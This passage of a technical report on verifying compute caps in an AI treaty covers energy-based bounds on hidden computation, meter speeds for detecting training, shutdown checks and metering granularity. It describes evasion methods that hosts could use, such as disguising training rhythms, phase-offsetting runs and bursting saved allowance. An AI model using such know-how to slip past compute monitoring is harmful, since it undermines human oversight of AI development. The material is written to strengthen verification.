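Here *r*ₕᵢ and *r*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest energy per operation that the declared work might have, Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty about overhead energy, and *r*꜀ₒᵥ is the lowest energy at which the chip can perform a hidden operation. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Dividing by the machine's capacity gives the physical ambiguity, β, which is the largest hidden computation that the reading can't exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the same time:

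β = the smaller of [*h* × (*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) + Δ*P*₀ ÷ *F*ₘₐₓ] ÷ *r*꜀ₒᵥ and (1 − *h*) × γ.

In this formula, *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, Δ*P*₀ is the uncertainty about overhead in watts, *F*ₘₐₓ is the chip's top speed in the declared number format, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the format of the hidden work. More declared work makes it easier for the host to conceal other work but leaves less capacity to run it, so β is largest at an intermediate value of *h*.

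### The measurements

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips by running a matrix multiplication of fixed size in 60 variants, combining five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of values. The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of 25. The number format accounted for most of that range, typically changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two, and the location of the data by only about 4%.

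If the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran in 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. To estimate the overhead, the team measured an idle chip's power draw in several states, which ranged from 63 watts when cold to 96 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for meter error, the uncertainty in the overhead was 41 watts. To estimate the energy hidden work uses, they added growing amounts of 8-bit computation to a fixed job and measured the extra energy, which was at least 0.51 picojoules per operation.

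The A100's top speed is 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 8-bit, so γ is 2. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16, and (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

The host could thus hide up to 1.16 machines' worth of work. This is more than the chip could do in the whole period at its top 16-bit speed, because the hidden work runs in the faster format.

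This upper limit may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use the least possible energy at once. To test what a host could achieve in practice, the team ran pairs of jobs that used almost the same energy, one honest and one with hidden work added. The most they could hide without triggering the alarm was 0.41 machines. The true worst case for an A100 is between 0.41 and 1.16 machines.

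Either number is a problem for a cap. At its theoretical top speed, the 100-megawatt H100 site could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 41 days. If the lower number applied there, the site could hide 41% of those operations, or about 10²⁶, which is enough for a complete forbidden run. Monitoring for longer wouldn't help, because this ambiguity grows in proportion to the energy used, whereas random meter error averages out over time.

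### Conditions that would narrow it

A verifier who knows more than the energy total can lower β. Kimpson and colleagues add conditions one at a time, so each row of the table includes the conditions above it. The last column applies their figures to the 100-megawatt H100 site to show how long a host would need to hide 10²⁶ operations. These times are only illustrative, because the team tested single A100s and leaves open how to extend the formula to many chips that share power and cooling.

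| Condition added | β at most | Can a verifier meet it today? | Time to hide 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 | Only with a separate method of confirming the work | 14 days |
| Verifier reruns the declared work and knows the clock speed and where the data sat | 0.34 | No, because no method of observing the clock is ready | 48 days |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI computation tested | 0.071 | It is an assumption about the host's aims | 231 days |
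| Chip stayed warm throughout | 0.059 | It is an assumption, though a plausible one | 278 days |

The verifier can rerun the work to find out how much energy it should have used. This removes most of the uncertainty about declared energy, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the host's chips ran, because a chip's voltage and energy per operation both change with its clock speed. Without that speed, β is still about 1, hardly better than without rerunning. The chip could report its own clock speed, the site could lock all clocks at an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions. None of these three methods is ready for use, and every figure below 1 in the table depends on one of them.

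β is also 0.34 only if the verifier's hardware closely matches the host's. Three more A100s matched the first to within 2 or 3%. With a larger mismatch, as there might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

The largest improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that a cheater would want to do useful computation. Multiplying zeros uses the least energy of any operation on the chip, but it computes nothing useful. The team therefore measured two versions of a block from a real language model, running in 8-bit on real text. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. The team doesn't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, so a host with a more efficient method would have more room to cheat.

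The last condition rules out the coldest idle states because a chip that works throughout the period can't also be cold. A trusted device that measured overhead directly would reduce β further, to about 0.03. A β of 0.03 would still matter under a low cap. At β = 0.059, the H100 site could hide 10²⁴ operations in less than three days.

The real numbers could also be worse. The team could not control the clock speed, and a host that can control it might find a wider range of energy use than they did. They read energy from the chip's own counter, so their overhead figure leaves out the uncertainty that a meter on the building's supply would add.

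### Whether a finer record would help

Kimpson and colleagues leave open the possibility that a detailed power record could help measure computation. Their model lets energy per operation and overhead change freely, but real hardware is more constrained. Power can change only so fast, the chip's control software adjusts the clock in a characteristic way, and the chip can never exceed its top speed. The host may also have committed to a schedule. A verifier who modeled these limits could probably learn more from the full record than from its total, but nobody has yet measured how much more.

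The formula shows one case in which shorter intervals help. Suppose the host declares that a chip ran at top speed for twelve hours and then sat idle for twelve. Over the whole day, the declared share is 50% and β is 1.0. If the verifier checks the two halves separately, β is 0 for the first, because the chip had no room for undeclared work, and 0.26 for the second, because only the uncertainty about overhead remains. The average for the day falls to 0.13.

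This works only if the verifier can trust the schedule and the declared work uses more than 42% of capacity at least part of the time. Below that level, the formula gives the same answer for one daily total as for 24 hourly ones. Training at 40% of top speed is just below that level, so for an ordinary run, the verifier loses little except time if the host asks to report daily instead of hourly, unless someone finds a way to use the extra detail in hourly totals.

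### A trial with ordinary training jobs

These limits apply to an operator determined to cheat. To test how well energy predicts computation in ordinary training, a researcher ran 88 small jobs on two Nvidia V100s, older chips that companies once used to train leading models. The researcher used two-thirds of the jobs to learn how the energy readings relate to the number of operations, then predicted that number for the remaining jobs, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

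Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and the traffic between the two chips to the same simple formula raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three had the lowest error, 10.4%. The power-only formula needs only the energy and length of each job, so a coarse record would in principle be enough if its boundaries match the start and end of the job.

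The researcher then altered the jobs to mislead the estimators. The most effective alteration raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations appear to be just at the cap. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on unaltered jobs but also the easiest to mislead. Another alteration made the monitoring software count one job as four, which matters for a cap on single runs but not for a site-wide total.

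The errors are much smaller than the ambiguity that Kimpson and colleagues found, largely because the task was easier. All the jobs used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy, and the disguises could not use more than twice the normal chip time. The same person designed the estimators and the disguises, and the power readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a real host would control. The 12.9% figure is a fair guide to how well an energy total works when the host cooperates, but a treaty can't use it as a safety margin against a host that doesn't.

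### A cap written in megawatt-hours

A treaty could avoid the conversion by limiting energy directly. Hidden and declared operations would count against the same limit, so β would no longer matter. The verifier would only have to read the meter and check that no power bypassed it. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposals with numerical limits state them in operations, operations per second or numbers of chips, not in energy.

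One reason may be that an energy cap allows more computation as chips improve. An allowance of 98 GWh is enough for 10²⁶ operations on H100s with 16-bit numbers. On Rubin chips, it is enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁶ in the same format and 2 × 10²⁷ with 4-bit numbers. The parties would need a separate allowance for each generation of chip and a body with the power to revise it. The draft treaty already gives its governing body the similar job of revising the number of chips above which a cluster comes under the agreement.

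An energy cap also applies to all uses alike. If a hall needs 60 GWh a month to serve its users, the cap must allow at least that much, and the host could then turn users away and use the energy for training. A cap works better if the treaty limits all AI work at a site, or if the host has declared that a hall is lightly used. If the cap covers the whole site, cooling will use up more of the allowance in hot weather, so hosts will probably want the cap to apply only to the computing equipment.

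Limits on computing speed can be converted to power in the same way. Two proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten set strict limits of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. H100s running at top speed in 16-bit would draw about 14 and 142 megawatts at those limits. A supply line that can't carry more than the agreed power could enforce such a limit without reporting any data, but the parties would have to lower the agreed power as chips became more efficient. With Rubin chips and 4-bit numbers, 10¹⁹ operations per second takes only 0.7 megawatts.

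### Checking that a hall is off

If other methods fail and the draft treaty's governing body decides that it can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the host must switch them off. Inspectors or approved devices must then continually confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown the one measure that remains reliable in the worst case, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

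A coarse meter is well suited to checking a shutdown. A hall that has been shut down should draw almost no power, so the reading reveals almost nothing about the host's work. If the hall is drawing 50 megawatts, the verifier can tell that this is too much without knowing the energy per operation.

The clause should require the chips to be off, because idle chips leave room for hidden work. Even with no declared work, the formula from Kimpson and colleagues gives a β of 0.26, since the verifier can't tell a warm idle chip from a cold one doing a little computing. At the H100 site, that would be enough to hide 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

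The clause also has to specify how much power a closed site may use for lighting, security and pumps. At a 100-megawatt site, an allowance of 1% is 1 megawatt, enough to run about 400 Rubin chips. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months using 4-bit numbers. With an allowance of 100 kilowatts, the same run would take more than five years. If the lights and pumps had a separate supply, the parties could set the allowance for the chips at almost zero.

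Daily totals are usually frequent enough. A host could save up its allowance and use it in one burst that a daily total would not show, but the energy available for computing would be the same. At a site that has an allowance of 1 megawatt and needs only a tenth of it, the burst could last about 13 minutes a day at full power.

Inspectors would still have to check for generators and batteries behind the meter. Thermal imaging could help, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building.

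A shutdown is harder to confirm from energy totals when AI chips share a building with ordinary computers, because the ordinary computers stay on and their power use can mask a small number of AI chips. The draft treaty asks parties to avoid housing them together. Where they already share a building, the host could unplug only the AI chips and let inspectors confirm it with cameras or visits. The host could also take the chips out of the servers and stack them on a table, as Scher and Thiergart note, because AI chips can't run without racks, cooling and network equipment.

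## How fast a meter must be to tell training from inference

An energy total can't show whether a hall is serving users or training a model, so to tell them apart a verifier must look at how the hall's power rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulate a hall and test how coarse the readings can be before the fluctuations of inference hide a training run. They find that the verifier needs about two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. This holds for runs whose steps last between about 0.7 and 2 seconds, but some real runs have longer steps.

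### The simulated hall

In the simulation, one job, either training or inference, takes 90% of the hall's peak computing power. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. Each of these small jobs adds its own faint rhythm, so a detector that reacted to any rhythm would flag every hall. Each record lasts 300 seconds.

The team made inference deliberately noisy. Its power fluctuates at every frequency from 0.1 to 4 Hz, which covers all the simulated training cadences, and its total fluctuation in that range is larger than training's. But the contrast between peaks and their surroundings is only about a tenth of training's. The team also treated all the inference as one serving system. In a hall with many independent systems, the fluctuations would partly cancel, which should make it easier for the verifier to tell training from inference.

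The obvious test for training is to look for a sharp peak at one frequency over the whole record, but it works less well when the training cadence drifts, as it does in the simulation and in real runs. The test detected 98% of simulated training runs with a steady cadence, 59% when the cadence typically wandered by 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 Hz. All detection rates for the simulated hall assume a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning the detector wrongly flags one inference record in a hundred.

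### Following a rhythm that drifts

The team's own detector cuts the 300-second record into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly power fluctuates in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm, *L*. A frequency at the median strength has an *L* of 0, and one ten times stronger has an *L* of 2.3.

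Next, the detector picks one frequency per frame to form a path through the record. It chooses the path with the highest score:

*V* = (sum of *L* along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves up or down) ÷ 36.

Each move to a neighboring frequency carries a penalty of 1, so a move helps only if it raises the path's sum by more than 1. A training rhythm drifts slowly, so a path can follow it and collect high values with few penalties. Inference also has a strongest frequency in every frame, but that frequency jumps around, so a path must either take the penalties for following it or pass through weak frequencies. In one example, an inference record scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

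There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The detector finds the best one with the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the record frame by frame and keeps only the best path to each frequency. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and astronomers have since used it to search for gravitational waves.

With 20 readings a second, the tracker detected every training run in the sample when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 Hz. A near-ideal test, given the exact spectra of training and inference loads, detected all of the runs. A better detector could therefore gain at most four percentage points at this meter speed.

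### Where detection fails

The team then made the meter slower, first by taking fewer snapshots and then by averaging each reading over a longer time.

| Meter setting | Training records detected | What happens to the rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 snapshots a second | Nearly all | It stays within the range the tracker searches |
| 1 snapshot a second | 33% | Most cadences turn up below that range |
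| 1 snapshot every 2 seconds | No better than chance | Every cadence turns up below that range |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% | It weakens but remains visible |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% | It largely cancels out |

Detection works at two snapshots a second even though such a meter can follow rhythms only up to 1 Hz and half of the simulated cadences are faster. The tracker still finds the faster ones because the simulated meter has no anti-alias filter, so a 1.2 Hz rhythm appears at a false frequency of 0.8 Hz. A sharp filter would remove that rhythm before sampling, and a verifier with two filtered readings a second would miss runs with steps shorter than one second. To keep everything up to 1.7 Hz, the top of the tracker's range, a filtered meter must sample at twice that frequency, or about 3.4 readings a second. A clause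 that specifies "2 Hz" without mentioning the filter could therefore mean either a nearly perfect detector or one that misses about half of all runs.

At one snapshot a second, the tracker fails partly because it doesn't search low enough frequencies. Cadences of 0.5 to 0.7 Hz and 1.3 to 1.5 Hz appear between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz, which the tracker still searches. They make up 40% of the simulated range, close to the 33% that it detected. The other cadences appear at lower frequencies, and a tracker that searched there might recover some of them, although the team didn't test this. A host that wants to protect its step time should therefore ask for averaging or a filter as well as fewer readings.

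A one-second average doesn't hide every run. It keeps about half the swing of a 0.6 Hz rhythm, so the third of records that the tracker still detected probably came from runs with slower steps.

### Steps longer than two seconds

Power in some large training runs fluctuates more slowly than in any run in the simulation. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) gives power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 chips. The team came from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia and had access to production data that outsiders lack. In that job, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The paper also reports that, depending on the scale of the job, a chip's power can drop once a second or more, or only once every tens of seconds.

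A ten-second training step produces a 0.1 Hz rhythm, which is below the tracker's range. The verifier can extend the range downward but then needs longer frames, because a 16-second frame contains fewer than two such steps. The meter could be slower, however. Detecting a rhythm takes a little more than two readings per cycle, so a reading every four seconds would in principle be enough to follow ten-second steps. Nobody has tested whether a tracker would still work under these conditions, and ordinary changes in user demand may be harder to separate from a rhythm that slow.

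Long steps weaken the host's protection too. A one-second average keeps 98% of the swing of a ten-second step. From the averaging formula, a window must be at least about 2.7 times as long as the step to guarantee that less than a tenth of the swing remains:

| Length of one training step | Shortest average that always removes 90% of the swing |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.7 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 27 seconds |
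| 30 seconds | 81 seconds |

A host whose training steps last one second might accept averages over a few seconds, but a host with thirty-second steps would have to ask for an averaging window of well over a minute. The two would need different clauses, and a rival could get a hint of how long a host's steps are from the window it asks for.

### Why one reading a second is enough inside the chip

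Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training with one reading a second, a rate at which the hall meter fails to do so. They read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which measure power, temperature, two clock speeds, processor and memory activity, memory occupied, and data entering and leaving the chip. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, covering training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Their classifier, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

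Reading a chip's counters once a second is also too slow to follow a one-second rhythm, but this classifier doesn't depend on that rhythm. It computes 166 features from the nine counters, such as how fast memory use grows and how much power varies. Many of these features change slowly, and all of them describe a single chip. A hall meter records only the combined power of everything behind it. If it reads too slowly to capture the rhythm the chips share, a few minutes of readings contain little else that could identify the job.

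The classifier worked on 30-second stretches, each containing 30 separate readings of every counter rather than a single average. Accuracy hardly fell with five-second stretches, but Rahman and Tajdari didn't test readings less frequent than about one a second. The verifier also can't rely simply on how hard a chip is working. Of the 286 set-ups Rahman and Tajdari examined that did no training, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. They concluded that a detector has to follow changes over time.

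The host controls these counters, so Rahman and Tajdari have to assume secure hardware that stops the host from altering the readings inside the chip or on the way to the verifier. An outside meter could check only one of the nine counters, the one for power. The two researchers plugged a desktop computer into a cheap wall meter that also took one reading a second. During ordinary jobs, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported. A host that forged the power counter would risk a mismatch with such a meter, but the meter couldn't check the memory or temperature readings.

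Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was right about 97% of the time, and about 95% of the time when they kept only one reading in 256. Even that thinned record has tens of thousands of readings a second, so the result doesn't show that a treaty could accept a much slower meter. The probe also records nothing slower than 34 Hz, so it can't directly record the slow swing in power that the hall meter relies on. It picks up the fine pattern within each training step, above all the drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights and spends much of its time waiting for memory.

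| Instrument | Readings a second | What gives training away | Result | What the verifier must secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall meter (simulated) | 2 or more | A rhythm shared by many chips | Nearly all runs detected, with 1% false alarms | The meter |
| Nine counters inside each chip | 1 | Memory use, load, power and data traffic | 98.2% accuracy | The reporting hardware in every chip |
| Probe on one chip's cables | About 39,000 to 10 million | The fine pattern within each step | 92 to 97% accuracy | A probe inside every monitored server |

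The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different jobs and measures of success. There is no single minimum speed for detecting training. Infrequent readings can be enough if verifiers get several trustworthy signals from each chip, but a verifier that can measure only the power of a whole hall needs about two readings a second.

### When the host disguises the run

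All three teams also tested hosts that try to disguise training. In the simulated hall, the strongest disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute records. But a large run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine many records.

To do this, Kimpson and colleagues work out for each record the share *p* of inference records that score at least as high. They turn it into a factor,

*e* = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*),

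and multiply the factors together as the records come in. A record with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which five records in a row with a *p* of 0.01 would achieve. For a host that runs only inference, the factors average 1. If the records are independent, the chance that the total ever passes 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

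With this method, the verifier caught 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching longer wouldn't help much with the remaining 13%, because for nearly all of them the total doesn't grow on average.

With the disguise, the host needed 93% more computation to train a model to the same quality, or 81% more after tuning its settings. At the 100-megawatt H100 site from the previous section, a 93% increase would stretch a 41-day run to 79 days and raise its energy use from 98 to 189 gigawatt-hours. A host that disguises its training from the fast meter would therefore be more likely to exceed a cap on energy. But the team measured the increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, and it could be quite different for a model thousands of times larger.

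The chip-level methods also had weak spots. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected an average of 95% of runs under disguises it had not been trained on, but only 43 to 87% under disguises that the pair designed with access to an earlier version of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99% of runs under three of their four disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. Their disguises reduced the host's training speed by 28 to 69%.

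### Loads that only look like training

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest hall would trigger about three alarms a day if the verifier judged each five-minute record separately, because a day contains 288 of them. Combining the records largely solves this problem. In 2,000 simulated days of honest inference, the combined test raised three false alarms.

Checking more records doesn't help when a harmless load has a steady rhythm, because such a load looks like training in nearly every record. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a scientific program with a training-like cycle, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Three classifiers that perfectly separated ordinary inference from training each flagged at least 97% of the records from all five loads as training.

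Faster readings wouldn't solve this in general. One of the five loads carried out every part of a training step and then discarded the result. Its power record matches real training's, so no power analysis can tell them apart. A host has little reason to run that job, but it might well run the other four, or the prompt-reading servers and bulk jobs that can also resemble training.

Hardware can produce a rhythm too. On a real A100, the team found a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's own power management and appeared whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large hall because the controllers of separate chips aren't synchronized. Their combined power swing should grow only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from training grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' combined swing would be about 100 times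 that of one chip, while the training swing would be 10,000 times that of one chip.

Inspectors could list the harmless rhythms in each hall, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors, but they would need access to the hall's equipment, and many hosts would resist that. A simpler rule is to treat an alarm as a reason to question the host, who could then explain which job produced the rhythm and offer evidence. Treating the alarm as proof of a breach would punish some hosts for running inference on a regular schedule.

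An alarm also gives the verifier little information about the size of the run. The tracker can detect the rhythms of fine-tuning and small training runs too, so if the treaty allows these, the verifier would have to estimate the amount of computation separately.

### How little anyone has measured

The 2 Hz and half-second limits come from a simulation, so they could be higher or lower in a real hall. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the work with many real chips and an outside meter but don't yet have the equipment. To use the tracker now, a verifier would have to set its threshold from records of the same hall when nobody was training there, and would need some way to confirm that no training was happening.

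Electricity engineers have a similar shortage of data. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads and found no case in which someone fixed a model of a specific data center in advance and then successfully tested it against a new measured disturbance. This shows how rarely companies let outsiders compare a model with a real building, but it isn't direct evidence against the tracker, because the models reviewed mostly predict how a site responds to grid faults.

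One of the few public measurements comes from the American utility Dominion Energy. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines power swings at a substation that feeds a data center. The swings were noticed after a nearby line failed, so they first looked like a grid stability problem, but longer records showed that they were just the data center's load cycling. Cheerla puts the frequency at about 0.40 Hz, which is within the tracker's range.

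This confirms that a rhythm can reach a meter outside the building. But frequency alone is weak evidence, because a 0.40 Hz cycle could come from training with 2.5-second steps, from fine-tuning or from some other repeating job.

Better data may come from utilities that now limit such swings. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, another American utility, limits variation in a large site's power to 10 megawatts at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz. Checking that limit directly requires more than ten readings a second, several times as many as the tracker needs. Some hosts will therefore already have a meter fast enough to show their training rhythm, but the limits also give them a reason to smooth it out.

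### What minute and hourly readings can still show

When readings are too slow to show steps, the verifier can look at how a hall's load changes over the day. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large and fairly constant industrial load in hourly figures. Inference load varies with user demand, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that the servers behind an AI assistant all become busier together when millions of people open it at the start of the workday.

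Suppose a hall declared for inference usually rises from 60 megawatts at night to 100 in the afternoon. If its hourly figures then stay near 90 for a week, the verifier has grounds to ask what changed. But the flat load might come from a bulk inference job or from serving users in more timezones, rather than from training.

This evidence also takes days to collect, because a meter needs a full day to record one daily cycle and several days to show with confidence that the cycle has gone. By the estimates in the previous section, a 100-megawatt site with Rubin chips using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers could perform between a quarter and a half of a 10²⁶-operation run in one day. Hourly data might reveal a long run on older chips in time to stop it, but a short run on new chips could finish before the data revealed it.

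Readings every minute would also reveal sudden drops in power. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a site's power can fall from near its maximum toward an idle level of 20 to 25% within seconds when software idles many chips at once, and recover just as quickly. If a 10-megawatt hall fell to 2.5 megawatts for 30 seconds, the average for that minute would drop by 37.5%, but the hourly average would drop by only 0.6%. A training run can cause such a drop because its chips all wait together while the software saves a checkpoint or recovers from a failure. This would be unusual in a hall of independent inference servers, so repeated drops could help the verifier identify training. However, nobody has measured how often they occur in halls that do no training.

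Research on supercomputers shows that records of power or chip activity can identify jobs when the operator isn't hiding them. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) identified the programs running on a whole rack from a single power sensor, without assuming how many there were. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released labeled job data so that researchers could compare ways of recognizing workloads. Neither shows how well a verifier could separate training from inference using a hall's power averaged over ten seconds, a minute or an hour, and there seems to be no published test of this. Until someone runs one, verifiers can use slow data to decide which halls to examine more closely, but they won't know how often a verdict based on that data would be wrong.

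### The same rhythm gives the step time

When the tracker detects a run, the path it finds also shows how long each step lasts. It searches frequencies 0.0625 Hz apart, so for a rhythm near 1 Hz it gives the step time to within about 3%. A rival with the same readings could do the same calculation and use the step time to estimate the product of model size and batch size. One-second averages hide most of this rhythm from the rival, but they also make the verifier miss about two-thirds of runs.

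The parties can still remove detail that only the rival wants. A filtered meter that takes four readings a second preserves rhythms up to nearly 2 Hz, which covers the tracker's whole range. It hides anything faster, including the power fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz that, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), can occur within the computing phase of each step. For this purpose, the verifier doesn't need the ten readings a second that rack and hall meters typically offer.

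The verifier could also take fast readings only some of the time. Five minutes of readings is enough to detect an undisguised simulated run, so the verifier could record twelve five-minute periods a day, at random times, and receive hourly totals for the rest. The rival would still learn the step time, but it would miss most of the interruptions and see changes in speed only from one sample to the next. Disguised runs would be harder to detect. An hour of records was enough to detect 44% of the hardest ones, about half as many as a full day of records.

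An unfiltered meter that takes exactly two snapshots a second records a 0.8 Hz rhythm and a 1.2 Hz rhythm at the same frequency. This helps the host because the tracker detects either rhythm, but the rival can't tell whether a step lasts 1.25 or 0.83 seconds. However, the rival could soon work out which it is, because when a congested link slows the run, the recorded frequency falls if the true rhythm is 0.8 Hz and rises if it is 1.2 Hz. To hide the step time completely and still detect training, the parties would need a device that runs the tracker inside the hall and releases only the result.

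## Moving the meter from the rack to the hall

A host that wants to reveal less can also ask for measurements that are coarser in space, with one meter on a hall's power supply instead of one on each rack. The meter can take readings as often as before, but the verifier receives only the hall's total. How much detail this removes depends on whether the machines' power use rises and falls together.

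Meta has published the layout of a 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. As Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe it, three main switchboards feed each hall, so a "hall meter" there would really be three meters. Dividing the site's totals evenly gives these approximate sizes:

| Metering boundary | Number at the site | Power | AI chips inside |
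|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of AI chips | 2,300 | 49 kilowatts | 36 |
| Main switchboard | 60 | 2.5 megawatts | 1,400 |
| Hall | 20 | 7.5 megawatts | 4,200 |
| Site | 1 | 150 megawatts | 83,000 |

### Independent servers blur together

Suppose a hall has *M* similar servers that fluctuate independently. At any moment some draw more than their average and others less, so most of the fluctuation cancels. The hall's average power grows in proportion to *M*, but the typical size of its fluctuations grows only with √*M*. Relative variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, therefore shrinks:

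relative variation of the hall = relative variation of one server ÷ √*M*.

Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, measured the power use of servers answering requests, trained a model to imitate it, and simulated a day in a hall of 240 servers. The requests followed real traffic to a coding service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Relative variation in power use was 0.583 for a single server and 0.127 for the whole site.

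If the servers had been independent, the site's figure would have been only 0.583 ÷ √240, or 0.038. Most of the difference probably comes from daily demand, which all the servers share. When the power of any two servers has a correlation of *ρ*, the formula becomes

*v*ₘ = *v*₁ × √[1/*M* + (1 − 1/*M*) × *ρ*],

where *v*₁ is the relative variation of one server and *v*ₘ that of the hall. A correlation of just 0.04 is enough to explain the simulated result. As the hall grows, the 1/*M* term fades away but the correlation stays.

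A hall with 2,000 servers that average 10 kilowatts each would draw about 20 megawatts. That total would vary by only 1.3%, or about 260 kilowatts, if the servers' power draws were independent, but by about 12%, or 2.4 megawatts, if each pair had a correlation of 0.04. Nearly all the variation left at a large site therefore comes from shared demand. Summing over more servers doesn't remove it, so a host that wants to hide its daily pattern has to ask for a longer reporting interval.

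Wilkins and colleagues point out that requests at real sites are often more strongly correlated than in their simulation. They also averaged the site's power over 15-minute intervals, which itself removes some variation.

### One large run keeps its rhythm

In a synchronized training run, the racks' power swings add up instead of canceling. If *N* racks follow the same pattern, the hall's swing is *N* times one rack's swing and the same percentage of total power. If a 20-megawatt hall were devoted to one run and drew 30% less power while synchronizing, its power would swing by 6 megawatts. That is about 23 times the 260 kilowatts by which the power of 2,000 independent servers typically varies.

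The chips aren't perfectly aligned, though. Ardestani and colleagues found that peaks on different chips and racks are milliseconds apart even in synchronized training. If these offsets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* seconds, a rhythm of frequency *f* keeps this share of its swing in the sum:

*e*^(−2π²*f*²*σ*²).

With offsets of 5 milliseconds, a 1 Hz rhythm loses less than 0.1% of its swing, while a 100 Hz fluctuation loses more than 99%. The sum therefore blurs much of the fine pattern within each step, even if the hall meter is fast enough to record it, but it doesn't hide the step time of a large run.

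The power swings of separate training runs can reinforce or offset each other. In *Data Center Developments for Flexible Generation Dispatch*, Fischer, Alden and colleagues added up real and synthetic power records of racks training models. The total swung by 12% to 50%, depending on how the jobs overlapped. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying some launches by a few seconds so that the swings of different jobs partly cancel.

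A host could use the same trick against a hall meter. Two equal runs with a cadence of exactly 1 Hz, started half a cycle apart, would cancel each other's 1 Hz rhythm. The host would have to keep the cadences closely matched. If they differed by only 0.01 Hz, the runs would go from canceling to reinforcing each other in 50 seconds, and a five-minute record would contain periods of both.

### How small a share of the load still shows

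To test whether other work could hide a training run, Kimpson and colleagues lowered the main training run's share of peak power in the simulated hall from 90% to 20%. Their line tracker still detected training in every record.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the tracker may sometimes have followed the rhythm of a different run. The rest of the load was still the eight small training and fine-tuning runs, each taking 10% at the 20% setting. In a separate test, a training run and unrelated work each made up half the load on a meter, and all three classifiers the team tried detected the training run every time. But nobody has tested a run below 20% of the load, or one at 20% with inference making up the rest.

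A rough calculation suggests that smaller shares might be detectable. If *n* servers in the 2,000-server hall train together and each draws 3 kilowatts less while synchronizing, their total draw swings by 3*n* kilowatts. If the other servers vary independently, their total draw typically varies by 5.83 × √(2,000 − *n*) kilowatts. The two amounts are equal when *n* is about 85, or 4% of the hall. In a hall ten times as large, they are equal at about 270 servers, or 1.4%. A larger hall could therefore hide a larger run, though not in proportion to its size.

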